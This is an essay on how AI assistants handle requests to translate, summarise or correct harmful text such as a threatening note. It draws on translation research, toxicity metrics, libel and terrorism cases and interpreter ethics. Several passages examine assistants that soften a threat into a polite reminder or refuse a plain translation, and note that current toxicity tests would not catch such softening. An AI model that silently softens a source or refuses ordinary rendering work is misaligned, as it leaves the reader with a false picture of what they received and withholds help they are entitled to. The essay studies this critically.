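# When an AI assistant is asked to translate, summarise or edit harmful text: faithfulness against harmlessness

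## The conflict, and what makes a rendering faithful

In a *transformation task*, a user gives an AI assistant such as ChatGPT a *source text* to translate, transcribe, summarise, paraphrase, correct or reformat. The assistant returns a *rendering*, which changes the form of the text and should add no content of its own. Users expect a rendering to be faithful, so that someone who reads only the rendering knows what was in the source. The company that built the assistant expects its output to be harmless. Most source texts are harmless, but these expectations conflict when a source contains slurs, threats, propaganda or dangerous instructions that the assistant would not write from scratch. Interpreters, journalists and courts faced the same conflict long before language models existed, and they did not all resolve it the same way.

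Suppose a tenant finds a note under her door in a language she cannot read, pastes the text into an assistant and asks what it means. The writer calls her an ethnic slur, orders her out by Sunday and threatens to break her legs if she stays. The assistant could answer in four ways.

| Output | What the tenant reads | What she then knows |
|---|---|---|
| Full rendering | "Last warning, [slur]. Be out by Sunday or I'll break your legs," with an English slur spelled out | Everything the writer put in the note |
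| Softened rendering | "This is a final reminder. Please move out by Sunday to avoid trouble." | The deadline, but neither the hatred nor the danger |
| Rendering with a marked change | "Last warning, [ethnic slur for people from your country]. Be out by Sunday or I'll break your legs." | Everything except the word itself |
| Refusal | "I can't help with this text." | That the assistant objects to something in it |

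*Softening* makes a rendering milder than its source by replacing or dropping harsh content. A *marked change* also departs from the source, but shows the reader where, with asterisks, a bracketed note or a stated omission. In a *refusal*, the assistant openly declines all or part of the task. Of the four outputs, only the softened one leaves the tenant with a false belief, which she cannot detect because she cannot read the original.

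The problem changes with who makes the request and what the note contains. The writer of the note might want it translated into the tenant's language in order to push it under her door. A reporter who covers harassment in the building might want to quote it in an article that members of the insulted group will read. A court may need the note as evidence, and the exact slur could affect whether the threat counts as a hate crime. Or the tenant might be the one asking, as before, but the note also contains instructions for making a weapon. She needs to know that the instructions are there, but she hardly needs each step.

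### What developers restrict, and four kinds of harm

*Content standards* are a developer's rules on what its assistant may output. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, ranks its rules by authority. The highest are prohibitions that no user can lift, including those on helping with acts of violence or with biological and nuclear weapons. The lowest are guidelines that context can override. For example, a model avoids swearing by default, but a user can lift that default by asking for a realistic pirate, even without mentioning swearing. A request to translate a vulgar text could plausibly lift it too. Quoted text has no authority under these rules, so an assistant translating an instruction has no reason to follow it.

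In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization among them. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) judged the new version philosophically and practically similar to the old. Faithfulness to intent differs from faithfulness to a source text, though the two often coincide. The tenant intends to learn what she has received, and an accurate translation helps her do that, but it also helps the writer of the note, who intends to frighten her.

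Whether a text does harm depends on more than how unpleasant it is. A slur offends when people read it, above all the people it targets, and the offence depends heavily on the word itself. The harm from a threat or incitement to violence depends on who passes the text to whom. Explaining a threat to the tenant helps to protect her, but delivering it to her on the writer's behalf completes the threat. Any reader able to follow usable dangerous information, such as the weapon instructions, can act on it, whatever its tone and whoever wrote it. The harm from exposing private facts depends on who learns them. If the writer mentions the tenant's illness or immigration status, a rendering in the newspaper reveals those facts to thousands of people who did not know them, while a rendering for the tenant tells her nothing new about herself.

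Developers draw somewhat similar lines. According to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 version of the Model Spec has a "prohibited" tier that contains only sexual content involving minors, a "restricted" tier that covers information hazards and sensitive personal data, and a "sensitive" tier that covers material such as erotica and gore. It also has separate rules for hateful content, extremist violence and privacy. The four kinds of harm above leave out erotica and gore, so they don't include everything developers worry about, but they do cover what the note can contain.

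### Four layers of faithfulness

A rendering can be faithful in one respect and unfaithful in another, which is why "was it accurate?" often gets no useful answer. Four layers of a text need separate treatment:

- Wording: the exact words, with their spelling and punctuation.
- Meaning: what the text asserts, asks or orders. In the note, this is who must leave, by when, and what will happen otherwise.
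- Register: the level of language, whether formal, casual or vulgar.
- Force: what the writer does with the words, and how strongly. To threaten is not to advise, and to insult someone is not to describe them.

A translation can easily keep the force of a text but lose its register, or the reverse. "Should you remain after Sunday, I shall have your legs broken" keeps the threat but loses the crude register, while "Time to get packing, mate" stays casual but loses the threat. A translator who checks only that the tone is about right, or only that the wording isn't too polite, will miss one of these errors.

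Transformation tasks differ in which layers they must preserve.

| Task | Must keep | May change | Applied to the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription | All four layers | The medium, such as handwriting to type | The slur stays as written, misspelling included |
| Translation | Meaning, register, force | Wording, which cannot survive a change of language | A slur and a threat of matching strength |
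| Summary | Central meaning and its force | Wording, register, detail | "The writer insults your ethnicity and threatens to injure you unless you leave by Sunday" |
| Paraphrase | Meaning and force | Wording, and register if the user asks | Other words, still a threat |
| Correction | Everything that is not an error | Spelling, grammar, punctuation | The misspelt slur comes back spelled correctly |

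Different kinds of harm also lie in different layers. Offence lies mostly in wording and register, a threat in meaning and force, and the harm of dangerous information or private facts in meaning alone. Softening can therefore reduce offence, at some loss of faithfulness, but weapon instructions work just as well in polite prose. A summary can leave out detail, so an assistant can tell the tenant that the note includes instructions for a weapon without passing on any of them.

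This scheme is hard to apply in two cases. In the first, the slur has no equivalent in the target language. Meta's researchers met this problem when they built lists of toxic words in 200 languages for *No Language Left Behind* (2022), the report on a translation system of the same name. They had professionals translate an English list and found that ethnic slurs might be the hardest terms to translate. Translators who felt obliged to fill every entry introduced errors, so the researchers began to ask them first whether a direct equivalent existed. For terms with no clear English counterpart, translators supplied an explanation or a description.

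Someone translating the note has the same choices. The nearest slur in the target language keeps the register and force but may name a different group or carry a history that the original lacks. A neutral name for the group keeps the meaning but turns an insult into a description. A general insult such as "bastard" stays vulgar and hostile but hides that the hostility is ethnic. The last choice is to keep the foreign word and explain it in brackets as "a contemptuous term for people from your region, stronger than 'foreigner'". This makes the threat clumsy to read, but it lets the reader recover every layer of its meaning. Since the most informative rendering here contains no slur in the target language, faithfulness cannot simply mean putting a bad word wherever the source has one.

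The second case is a three-line summary of a hypothetical hateful post of six hundred words. The author blames a minority for a town's housing shortage, repeatedly compares its members to vermin and ends by urging readers to drive them out. A three-line summary can't keep the wording and doesn't need to keep the register. A faithful one would be "The author blames the minority for the housing shortage, describes its members in dehumanising terms and calls on readers to drive them out." An unfaithful one would be "The author raises concerns about pressure on housing and calls for change." Neither contains a slur, but the second loses the force of the post, and with it the main thing a moderator, a police officer or a worried neighbour would want to know. A summary can also make the post seem more extreme than it was, by giving one of its three lines to the ugliest phrase when that phrase was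 marginal to the original.

### Five things a translator can do with non-standard text

The layers describe what a rendering should preserve. *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden, 2025) studies how translators handle messy online writing. It examines the instructions behind four collections of translated social media text in English, French and German, and identifies twelve features whose treatment such instructions have to specify, from spelling mistakes and emojis to swearing. It then sorts the possible treatments into five actions.

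*Normalising* turns the non-standard feature into standard language, as when a translator corrects a typo. *Copying* carries it over unchanged, as with an emoji or a username. *Transferring* replaces it with an equivalent non-standard feature in the target language, so English "LOL" becomes French "MDR". *Omitting* leaves it out. *Censoring* replaces offensive language with something milder, so "fucked up" becomes "made a mistake". The first three came from the human guidelines. Nishimwe and colleagues added omitting and censoring, which none of the guidelines called for, because machine output contains them.

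Copying the slur in the note leaves the foreign word in place, transferring it supplies an English slur, and omitting or censoring it softens the text. The taxonomy has no category for a marked change, because it records what happens to the feature but not whether the reader can see the change, which matters a good deal to the tenant.

The four guidelines disagreed widely. The most standardising collection, RoCS-MT, and the least standardising, PFSMB, share only five of twelve rules. They differ partly because the collections had different purposes. RoCS-MT cleaned up the source sentences before translation to get consistent, high-quality results. FooTweets, a collection of posts about the 2014 football World Cup, was built to study sentiment, so it kept the informal tone. A translation that is good by one standard can score badly by the other, and Nishimwe and colleagues conclude that no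 single correct target exists.

All four agree, however, that translators should transfer open swearing. They are unanimous on only four other features: grammar, spelling, emojis, and a group made up of web addresses, usernames and repost marks. This is decent evidence that people who disagree about nearly everything else in informal text regard softening profanity as a mistake. The evidence doesn't cover the whole note, because swearing is milder than an ethnic slur or a threat, and RoCS-MT had filtered out explicit and triggering posts beforehand.

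The four guidelines differ on masked swearing. When a writer typed "f*ck", three have the translator restore the full word, and only PFSMB keeps the mask. Restoring the word is an odd choice if the aim is faithfulness, because the writer chose the asterisk, perhaps out of politeness or to get past a filter, and the full word makes the translation harsher than the original.

Even a rule everyone agrees on takes judgement to apply. One FooTweets post warns people not to "fuck with" America. The human translator wrote *leg dich nicht mit Merica an*, a German idiom for telling people not to pick a fight, which loses the vulgar register but keeps the meaning and force. When the researchers told Gemma-2-9B, a small language model from Google, to follow the guidelines and keep profanity, it produced *Fick nicht mit Merica*, which keeps the vulgarity but garbles the meaning by translating the verb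 literally.

### Toxic in, toxic out, and nothing added

Meta's researchers had already argued in *No Language Left Behind* that a general-purpose translation system should, like a human translator, be able to translate any source text, including toxic language, and should add no toxicity that the source lacks. Following this principle, they removed training sentence pairs in which one side contained several more toxic items than the other, because a system learns to mistranslate from mismatched examples. They did not remove all toxic language, since a system trained without it could not translate such words even where their use is harmless. They made an exception for training text they had produced by machine-translating web pages, where pornographic and toxic material was common.

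Toxic content that appears only in the rendering is called *added toxicity*, and it has two main causes. In a mistranslation, a harmless word in the source becomes an offensive one. *No Language Left Behind* reports a Northern Kurdish sentence about a dinosaur's claw in which "claw" was translated into English as "penis". In a hallucination, the offensive word corresponds to nothing in the source. A Wolof sentence about biological clocks, for example, was translated as one about "self-absorbed idiots". The researchers could often tell the two apart by estimating how much the source sentence contributed to the offensive word, compared with the words already generated. The source's share was 0.68 for "penis" and 0.35 for "idiots".

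Added toxicity is harder to measure across hundreds of languages than to define. The 2022 method looked for words in the translation that were on a list of toxic words and had no listed counterpart in the source. In a test on online comments, the English list caught about 71% of the toxic ones. The lists for other languages caught about 23% on average in machine translations of the same comments, even though the researchers counted only languages with reasonably good translations. A word list can't catch "I'll break your legs", because each word is harmless on its own. If a list contains the full swear word but not "f*ck", the method would presumably count restoring the word as added toxicity, although three of the four guidelines above require restoring it. *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (2022) applied automatic detection to translations of more than 472,000 English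 sentences about demographic groups into 164 languages, and found added toxicity in 0% to 5% of cases, depending on the language. The rate tended to be highest in languages with little training data.

Definitions shifted as the tools changed. *Seamless* (2023), on Meta's later speech translation models, counts added toxicity only where the input had no toxic content. Under that definition a system that turned the tenant's note into something still more vicious would commit no error. Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026), in *Omnilingual MT*, use a graded definition instead: added toxicity is the increase in toxicity from source to translation. They trained a classifier, OmniTOX, that gives every sentence a raw toxicity score *z*. Because such a classifier may rate whole languages as harsher than others, they subtract each language's average score on ordinary, non-toxic sentences, written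 *μ*. The added toxicity of a translation is then

Δ = (*z*_target − *μ*_target) − (*z*_source − *μ*_source).

A translation is flagged when Δ exceeds a threshold, set to allow about 5% false alarms, and the classifier gives the translation more than a 20% probability of being toxic. The second condition screens out trivial differences between two harmless sentences.

Across 207 languages, all four systems that Alastruey and colleagues tested stayed below 1.5%. The highest rate was 1.10%, for an older Meta model translating into English, and the lowest was 0.04%, for one of the new models translating out of it. They read this as a sign that the systems reliably preserve the toxicity of the source. But the test sentences were non-toxic by design, so the experiment shows only that current systems seldom add toxicity. The method as they applied it could not have shown whether the systems preserve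 toxicity already in the source, because it flags only large positive values of Δ. Suppose the tenant's note has a corrected score of 3. A full rendering would also score about 3, giving a Δ near zero, and the softened rendering might score −2, giving a Δ of −5. Neither would be flagged, so a system that softened every threat would pass the test.

The formula could also detect deleted toxicity, given toxic source texts and a threshold for large negative values. *ReSeTOX* (2023) describes both added and deleted toxicity as significant mistakes where a translation has to represent its source, but its proposed remedy addresses only added toxicity. When the system detects added toxicity, it adjusts itself and searches for a new translation. In some of the reported examples, the new version drops the toxic word or loses some of the source's meaning.

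With language models, the balance of risks has probably moved further from added toxicity. *SynCED-EnDe 2025* (2025), a collection of deliberately flawed translations for training error detectors, reports that language models produce openly toxic errors so rarely that slurs and insults had to be inserted on purpose. The remaining errors are subtler and harder for automatic checks to find. In *Towards Reliable Machine Translation*, Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa (2026) trained models to spot translations that seriously distort the meaning of their source. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, a fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini scored 0.94 on *SynCED-EnDe 2025* but 0.51 on an older collection with subtler shifts of meaning. GPT-4o-mini is far from the strongest model of 2026, so these scores are weak evidence of what the best current models can do. The gap between the two collections is the more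 durable finding, and it matters here because turning a threat into a polite reminder is one of the subtler errors.

### When does a changed word matter?

A faithful rendering can depart from its source, as every translation does. The U.S. Supreme Court considered which alterations matter in a quotation in *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc., et al* (1991), a libel case over a long article by the journalist Janet Malcolm. Her subject was Jeffrey Masson, a psychoanalyst whom the Sigmund Freud Archives had dismissed. Malcolm had taped more than forty hours of interviews, and Masson sued over six passages that she printed in quotation marks but that did not match the tapes. As a public figure, he had to show that she published falsehoods knowingly or recklessly, so the Court had to decide what makes an altered quotation false.

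The Court held that a deliberate alteration of a quotation counts as a knowing falsehood only if it "results in a material change in the meaning conveyed by the statement." Meaning here includes whatever the manner of expression conveys, so the test covers register and force. The Court rejected Masson's stricter rule, under which any deliberate change beyond grammar and syntax is a falsehood. Reporters always tidy speech, and the justices saw no way to separate tidying from other changes except by asking what the words convey to a reasonable reader. They also rejected the lower court's more lenient rule, which had protected any quotation that was a "rational interpretation" of what the speaker said, because readers take quotation marks to mean that they are getting the speaker's words and not the writer's interpretation.

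In one of the six passages, Masson said on tape that he "just liked" an old family name he had taken up, and in print he said "it sounded better". The Court held that difference immaterial. In another, he said on tape that senior analysts considered him much too junior to be seen with, and in print he said that to them he was "like an intellectual gigolo". The Court held that a jury could find that difference material because the phrase suggests someone who trades integrity for gain. In a third, Masson recounted on tape that the head of the archives had urged him to keep silent because it was honourable, because he would save face and because he might get his position back. Malcolm cut the last two reasons, which made Masson seem to refuse to do the honourable thing. The Court based its finding on the missing reasons and did not mention that she had also cut a "Fuck you" from his reply.

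Justice White, joined by Justice Scalia, thought the test was too lenient. He argued that a reporter who puts words in quotation marks asserts that the speaker said them, and is lying if he knows otherwise, whether or not the meaning changes much. Under the majority's rule, White wrote, "the reporter may lie a little, but not too much." He thought a writer who is unsure of the words should report the substance without quotation marks. Masson won the right to a trial but eventually lost the case. According to *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*, an article from Middle Tennessee State University, the jury in a second trial found some statements false and one defamatory, but not written with the recklessness that libel requires.

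Libel law protects the person quoted, but a softened note flatters its writer, who would have nothing to sue over, and harms its reader. For renderings, the test therefore has to protect the reader. The Court's question, whether the altered version has a different effect on the reader's mind from the true one, still works for this purpose. "Please move out by Sunday to avoid trouble" fails, because a tenant who reads it might ring her landlord when she should ring the police. The version with "[ethnic slur for people from your country]" passes for her, since she would act on it exactly as she would on the full text. It might not pass in court if the case depends on which slur the writer used. White's remedy suits that situation, because the brackets mark the one place where the rendering doesn't claim to quote the note, and a judge who needs the word can see where to ask for it.

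## Who is responsible for words passed on from someone else

An interpreter who repeats a slur or a threat can tell anyone who objects that the words are someone else's. An assistant that translates the tenant's note in full could say the same. Whether this is a good defence depends on what makes words belong to someone, since several people can be responsible for a single sentence.

### Three roles in one speaker

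In *Footing*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1979) argued that the everyday notion of a speaker is too crude to describe how people talk, and he split it into three roles. The *animator* voices the words, the *author* chose them, and the *principal* is the person whose position they express. Someone chatting with a friend usually fills all three roles. When a spokeswoman reads out a statement that a colleague drafted for a minister, she is the animator, the colleague is the author and the minister is the principal.

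The same roles separate several things an assistant might do with the note.

| Situation | Animator | Author | Principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The writer reads the note aloud | Writer | Writer | Writer |
| An assistant transcribes it | Assistant | Writer | Writer |
| An assistant translates it | Assistant | Writer for the message, assistant for the new wording | Writer |
| An assistant summarises it as "The writer threatens to injure you" | Assistant | Assistant | Writer for the threat, assistant for the claim that he made one |
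| An assistant composes a threat at the writer's request | Assistant | Assistant | Writer |

In the last row the assistant has no quarrel with the tenant, yet nobody would call it a messenger.

Cecilia Wadensjö (1995), herself an interpreter between Russian and Swedish, applied the scheme to interpreters in *Dialogue Interpreting and the Distribution of Responsibility*. She added three matching ways of listening. A *reporter* listens to repeat what was said, a *recapitulator* to summarise it, and a *responder* to answer it. Interpreters are supposed to listen as reporters, and many describe themselves as a telephone or a copying machine, but Wadensjö's recordings show that this role is hard to keep up.

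In one of them, a Swedish police officer interviews a Russian-speaking midwife and gynaecologist, whom Wadensjö calls Alisa, about her application for a residence permit. He asks how she could use her profession in Sweden. Alisa says she will have to retrain, and the interpreter, Ilona, gives the Swedish equivalent. A few turns later, Alisa seems to mean mainly that she must learn Swedish. This puzzles the officer, because "retrain" suggests a new profession to him, and he asks in a lowered voice whether they can clear this up. Without checking with Alisa, Ilona replies that the confusion was her own fault and that Alisa had meant learning Swedish. After the interview, Ilona told Wadensjö with some irritation that it hadn't been her fault, since she had translated the word correctly.

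Wadensjö argues that the officer's question, and the change in his voice, invited Ilona to respond for herself. She did, and so began composing her own words instead of voicing Alisa's. On this account, the people in the room grant an interpreter the position of messenger from one turn to the next, so she can lose it mid-conversation even though she keeps the job title. In the same interview, Alisa remarked that Swedish medicine was probably less developed than Soviet medicine. Ilona passed this on in vaguer terms, which the officer could not have noticed because he knew no Russian. Wadensjö thinks the vagueness may have spared everyone embarrassment.

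American courts have had to decide whether an interpreter's words count as the interpreter's or the original speaker's, because defendants have a right to cross-examine the people whose statements prosecutors use against them. According to Ross (2014), in *A Defendant's Right to Confront His Translated Statements*, some courts treat the interpreter as a "language conduit", so the English words count as the defendant's own and there is nobody else to cross-examine. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagrees and treats the English words as the interpreter's statements. Both views are reasonable, because a translator chooses the words but not the message.

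### The messenger argument

The interpreter's answer can be set out as an argument:

1. The renderer neither composed the words nor endorses them.
2. People answer only for words that they compose or endorse.
3. So the renderer does not answer for the words.

In 2006, The Nation's *Lost in Translation* defended a convicted translator, arguing that good translators speak for others and not for themselves, and that he had only followed the lead of the lawyers who employed him.

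The claim that the renderer did not compose the words is strictly true only of transcription. Translators and summarisers choose the wording but not the underlying message, so it is more accurate to say that the renderer did not compose the message. Even then, the argument covers only content that came from the source, and the renderer is still responsible for accuracy. If an assistant turns "I'll break your legs" into "to avoid trouble", the assistant has added the mildness and can't attribute it to the writer.

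The claim that people are responsible only for what they compose or endorse is even weaker. Suppose the writer of the note pays a bilingual acquaintance to translate it into the tenant's language. The acquaintance knows what the translation is for and finds it disgusting. He neither composes the message nor endorses it, but his translation turns a note the tenant could not read into a threat the tenant can understand. He is in much the same position as a man who disapproves of burglary but drives a burglar to a house. People are also responsible for what they knowingly help others do, so the messenger argument shows at most that the acquaintance did not threaten the tenant himself, and leaves open whether he helped the writer do so.

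A translator cannot avoid knowing what a text says. This weakens the defence that a translator is like a postman, who isn't blamed for delivering a threat when he doesn't know what is in the envelope.

Mohammed Yousry, the translator whom The Nation defended, was convicted on a theory of this kind. According to the Second Circuit's opinion in *United States v. Stewart* (2009), Yousry translated for the lawyers of Omar Abdel Rahman, an Egyptian cleric serving a life sentence for terrorism-related crimes. Prison rules restricted the cleric's contact with the outside world to keep him from directing more violence. Yousry had permission to read to him and take dictation. On several visits he read out letters from members of an Egyptian militant group, some of whom wanted the cleric's blessing to end a cease-fire. He wrote down the replies, and he and the lawyer Lynne Stewart smuggled them out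 among their legal papers. During a visit in May 2000, which the government secretly filmed, Stewart made meaningless remarks in English while Yousry read, so that the guards would think all three were talking. She later told a Reuters reporter that the cleric had withdrawn his support for the cease-fire.

The court upheld Stewart's and Yousry's convictions for, among other things, giving material support to a conspiracy to murder. The statute requires that the helper know or intend that the support will serve such a crime. The prosecution argued that they had supplied the conspirators with the cleric himself, whose commands and approval the conspirators needed. This did not require Stewart and Yousry to agree with him. According to The New York Sun's *Lynne Stewart Translator’s Terror Trial*, the prosecutor told the jury that Yousry was neither a practising Muslim nor a fundamentalist. Yousry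 received 20 months in prison.

The case is a poor guide to ordinary interpreting because Yousry also helped to deceive the guards and get round the prison's rules. On a visit in February 2000, he and Abdeen Jabara, another of the cleric's lawyers, brought in a letter from the same militant leader, but Jabara would not let the cleric dictate a reply. Prosecutors never charged Jabara. The court distinguished him from Stewart because he had also refused to publicise the cleric's change of position.

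### Helping someone understand, helping someone send

The complicity objection works against the writer's acquaintance, but not obviously against an assistant that translates the note for the tenant. The source text and the translation could be the same in both cases, and either translation lets the threat reach her. The difference is that the acquaintance is working for the writer, who wants help sending the note, while the assistant is working for the tenant, who wants help understanding it.

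This line is easy to draw for the tenant and the writer, but some other requests strain it.

The writer pastes in his note and says that he is only letting off steam and will never deliver it. This is believable if he wants the spelling corrected in his own language, because people do write furious letters they never send. It is much less believable if he wants the note translated into the tenant's language, which he cannot read, because the translation has no obvious reader except her. The assistant has to judge how likely he is to send the note, and the language he wants it in is better evidence than his assurance.

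The tenant asks for a translation of the threatening note into the language of the local police and emails it to them. She sends the writer's words only to report them, so she is threatening no one. Sending a threat, in the sense that matters here, therefore means delivering it to its target on behalf of the person who made it. Both conditions are necessary, because a neighbour who finds the note first and has it translated to warn the tenant also delivers it to its target, but does so on the tenant's behalf and not the writer's.

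**Live two-way interpreting.** The writer knocks on the tenant's door, and they talk through a phone that interprets in both directions. He says he will break her legs. The assistant is now working for both of them, and the same sentence helps him send the threat and her understand it, so the distinction between helping the sender and helping the recipient doesn't settle the case. The best argument for a full rendering is that she is face to face with the man threatening her, so she needs to know about the threat more urgently than if it had come in a note. Interpreters' codes generally require a full rendering here too. This does deliver his threat, though his face and tone may already have conveyed some of it.

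Yousry's case is a harder version of live interpreting. The cleric and the militants both wanted their messages to get through, and the people in danger were in Egypt and had no part in the conversation. Interpreting the threat at the tenant's door is justified because she needs to know about it. Interpreting the cleric's replies had no similar justification, since the people they might harm would never hear them.

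### How the law divides the question

Courts can hold people responsible for passing on someone else's words, which counts against the messenger argument. The questions they ask depend on the harm.

The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Jersild v. Denmark* (1994) concerned a television journalist, Jens Olaf Jersild. In 1985 he interviewed three members of the Greenjackets, a racist youth group in Copenhagen, for a serious Sunday news programme. He cut between five and six hours of interview to a few minutes. In the broadcast the youths said that Black people were animals and not human beings, said something similar about other immigrants and described throwing paint in a sleeping man's face. Danish courts convicted the youths for some of these statements and Jersild for aiding and abetting them, and fined him 1,000 kroner. The Danish judges stressed that he had sought the youths out,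 encouraged them to say what he expected and kept the crudest parts. They also noted that the statements would hardly have been punishable if he had not broadcast them to a wide audience.

The European court held, by twelve votes to seven, that the conviction violated Jersild's freedom of expression. It agreed that he had helped to spread the remarks and did not accept that a journalist is a mere conduit. But it found the Danish judges' reasons relevant but insufficient, because the item as a whole did not appear to have the purpose of spreading racist views. The presenter had introduced the youths as extremists, Jersild had contradicted some of their claims, and the programme dealt with a matter of public concern. The majority said that punishing a journalist for helping to spread an interviewee's statements would seriously hamper the press and would need particularly strong reasons, though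 the youths themselves had no such protection.

The dissenters mostly disagreed with the majority about how far Jersild had distanced himself from the youths. Four of them thought that someone who cuts hours of talk down to the crudest remarks must at least add a clear statement of disapproval, and they asked what the people insulted were supposed to feel. Three others thought it too optimistic to expect viewers to reject the remarks unprompted. These serious objections apply to the reporter who wants to quote the tenant's note in an article. They hardly apply to a translation for the tenant herself, who doesn't need to hear that threatening people is wrong.

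By the time of the judgment, Denmark had come close to enacting the messenger argument in its 1991 Media Liability Act, under which a person who reads out or otherwise conveys a text is not responsible for its contents. The Act also makes the editor responsible for a statement in a recorded broadcast if, for example, the programme doesn't reveal who made it. So the messenger is exempt only because the Act makes someone else responsible. A broadcaster can also lose its protection by promoting the cause it reports on. In a later case, summarised in The Future of Free Speech's *ROJ TV AS v Denmark*, the European court refused to protect a television station that Danish courts had convicted of promoting the Kurdish militant group PKK through its programmes.

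In English and American defamation law, by contrast, someone who repeats a defamatory statement is generally liable as if they had made it first. Under this "repetition rule", attributing the statement to somebody else is no defence. Suppose the note also calls the tenant a thief. A newspaper that prints "an anonymous note accuses her of stealing from her neighbours" can't defend itself by proving that the note exists. It would have to show that she steals, or find another defence. The rule exists because repeating an accusation to a new audience damages the person's reputation again, whether or not whoever repeats it believes it.

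The main exception is for fair reports of official business. If a judge reads the note aloud in open court, a newspaper may report it, provided its account is fair and accurate. The newspaper can lose that protection if it makes the accusation materially worse. Some courts also protect neutral accounts of newsworthy accusations, so the press is often protected only if it reports faithfully. People who only distribute a text, such as newsagents, are usually not liable unless they knew or should have known what was in it. These rules don't affect a translation made for the tenant alone, because it tells nobody else that someone called her a thief.

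Terrorism law raises a third question, whether translating a text can count as supporting terrorism. The First Circuit's *United States v. Mehanna* (2013) concerned Tarek Mehanna, an American who flew to Yemen in 2004, aged 21, to look for a terrorist training camp, found none and went home after a week. In 2005 he began translating Arabic texts and videos, some produced by al-Qaeda, into English for a website whose members sympathised with the group. According to *Applying the Holder Standard*, a law journal article, the government called one of the texts, *39 Ways to Serve and Participate in Jihad*, a training manual, and the 39 ways include going to fight but also learning to swim and getting fit. Prosecutors presented the trip and the translations as two grounds for the same charges of supporting terrorism. The jury convicted Mehanna on every count without saying which ground it relied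 on, and he was sentenced to 210 months in prison.

The trial judge had told the jury that promoting a terrorist organisation's goals independently is not a crime, and that translating for the cause could count as material support only if Mehanna did it in coordination with al-Qaeda or at its direction. The First Circuit approved this instruction, which follows the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*. It upheld the convictions because the evidence about Yemen was enough by itself, and said it did not need to decide whether the evidence about the translations was also enough.

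Lawfare pointed out that by leaving the translations aside, the appeals court kept the case from becoming the important precedent that many had expected. Before the appeal was decided, Pochon (2013) argued that the case posed no grave danger to free speech, because the Supreme Court had already distinguished independent advocacy from support for a terrorist group. The Center for Constitutional Rights' *United States v. Mehanna (Amicus)* objects that no terrorist organisation requested or received the translations, so the prosecution had stretched "coordination" to cover ordinary speech. Scholars, publishers and translators who work on Islam and the Middle East also filed a brief.

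In the cases of Mehanna and Yousry, legal responsibility depended on what the translator knew and on his relationship with the people whose words he passed on, rather than on endorsement, as the messenger argument implies. Mehanna endorsed what he translated, and witnesses described his love for Osama bin Laden and his delight at videos of suicide bombings. Yet under the judge's instruction, his enthusiasm could not make the translations criminal unless he was working with al-Qaeda. Yousry went to prison for the messages he carried, although he endorsed none of them as far as the prosecution could tell. This is close to the distinction between helping someone understand a message and helping someone send it. Moral responsibility can extend further, because American law protects a great deal of speech that people may rightly be blamed for. Someone who independently translates a call to murder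 and posts it for sympathisers may deserve blame even if the law protects the translation.

### Neutral interpreters and their consciences

Moira Inghilleri (2008), in *The ethical task of the translator in the geo-political arena*, challenges from inside the profession the idea that a translator is only a messenger. Codes of ethics require interpreters to be impartial, but Inghilleri argues that this leaves them to make the hardest decisions alone, and that the right thing to do "can only ever be decided in the event itself." Her evidence comes from the memoirs of two American military linguists. Eric Saar, at Guantánamo Bay, took part in an interrogation in which a female soldier sexually tormented a Muslim prisoner. He had expected to approve of such methods but came out hating himself. Kayla Williams, in Iraq, mocked prisoners as part of an interrogation until one of them reminded her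 of a former boyfriend, who was Palestinian. She fell silent but stayed in the room, where her presence as a woman still served to humiliate the men. Afterwards she told the interrogator that she did not want to do it again, but she made no complaint and later blamed herself for that.

Both accounts make it hard to believe that a linguist in the room is only a channel. They are weaker evidence against neutrality itself, because Williams was insulting prisoners, which no code of impartiality allows, and a strictly neutral interpreter would have done less harm. The argument against neutrality is stronger when the interpreter only interprets and doing so makes the abuse possible. An interrogator can get little from a prisoner who can't understand the questions, so a faithful interpreter may be as necessary to the session as the guards.

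In her book *Interpreting Justice*, Inghilleri later extended the argument to asylum hearings. Andrew Chesterman, in his *Book review*, describes the book as more like a pamphlet, and says she wants interpreters to have more freedom to act on their personal ethics and to intervene so that clients are treated fairly. Boéri, in *Steering ethics toward social justice*, also wants to move the field beyond its traditional ethics, and looks to the volunteers who interpret for activist movements as a model.

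The usual reply is that people who don't speak the language of the police, the hospital or the court depend on interpreters for access to them. A native speaker can be rude to an official, tell an implausible story or make a damaging admission without needing anyone else's approval. If interpreters pass on only what they approve of, their clients lose that freedom. Clients also can't easily tell a sympathetic intervention from a hostile one. *Interpreting participation*, a chapter by Franz Pöchhacker, uses recordings from clinics and courts to illustrate how interpreters who took an active part, including certified ones, could prevent the people they served from taking part themselves. Ilona did something similar on a small scale. She meant well, but it was Alisa's application, and Alisa never got the chance to explain what she meant by "retrain".

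This reply justifies a strong presumption of neutrality, but not an absolute one. It rests on the interests of the people who need the interpreter, so it doesn't excuse someone who translates a threat for its writer, and does little to excuse someone who interprets for torturers. But it is a strong argument against interpreters editing what a client hears or says for the client's own good.

### Can an assistant claim the messenger's position?

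People treat a human interpreter as neutral partly because of the institutions behind her. In the Swedish system that Wadensjö describes, public-service interpreters work under an official code of conduct, public bodies pay them, and those with state certification must renew it every five years. Everyone in the room knows why the interpreter is there and whose words she is speaking. An assistant has sworn no oath and made no contract with the tenant or the writer. Developers publish rules for their models, but the tenant has probably never read them. The same assistant will also translate a letter, advise on it and write a better one within five minutes, so its role can change faster than Ilona's did.

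An assistant has to process every word in order to translate it, so it is also unlike a telephone company, which carries threats without knowing what they are. It is closer to the bilingual acquaintance than to the postman, whether or not a language model knows anything. An assistant can't pay a fine or go to prison, so if anyone is held responsible for a translated threat, it will have to be the user who sends it or, perhaps, the company that decided how the assistant should treat such requests. As with the Danish statute, excusing the messenger is acceptable only if someone else can still be held responsible.

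An assistant still doesn't have to treat the words it renders as its own. The oath and the contract make an interpreter's role visible and reliable, but the role itself is to pass on someone else's message accurately for people who need to understand it. An assistant can do that in a particular exchange, and to that extent it can use the interpreter's defence. The defence no longer applies once the assistant starts to contribute to the message, for example by making a translation more frightening at the writer's request.

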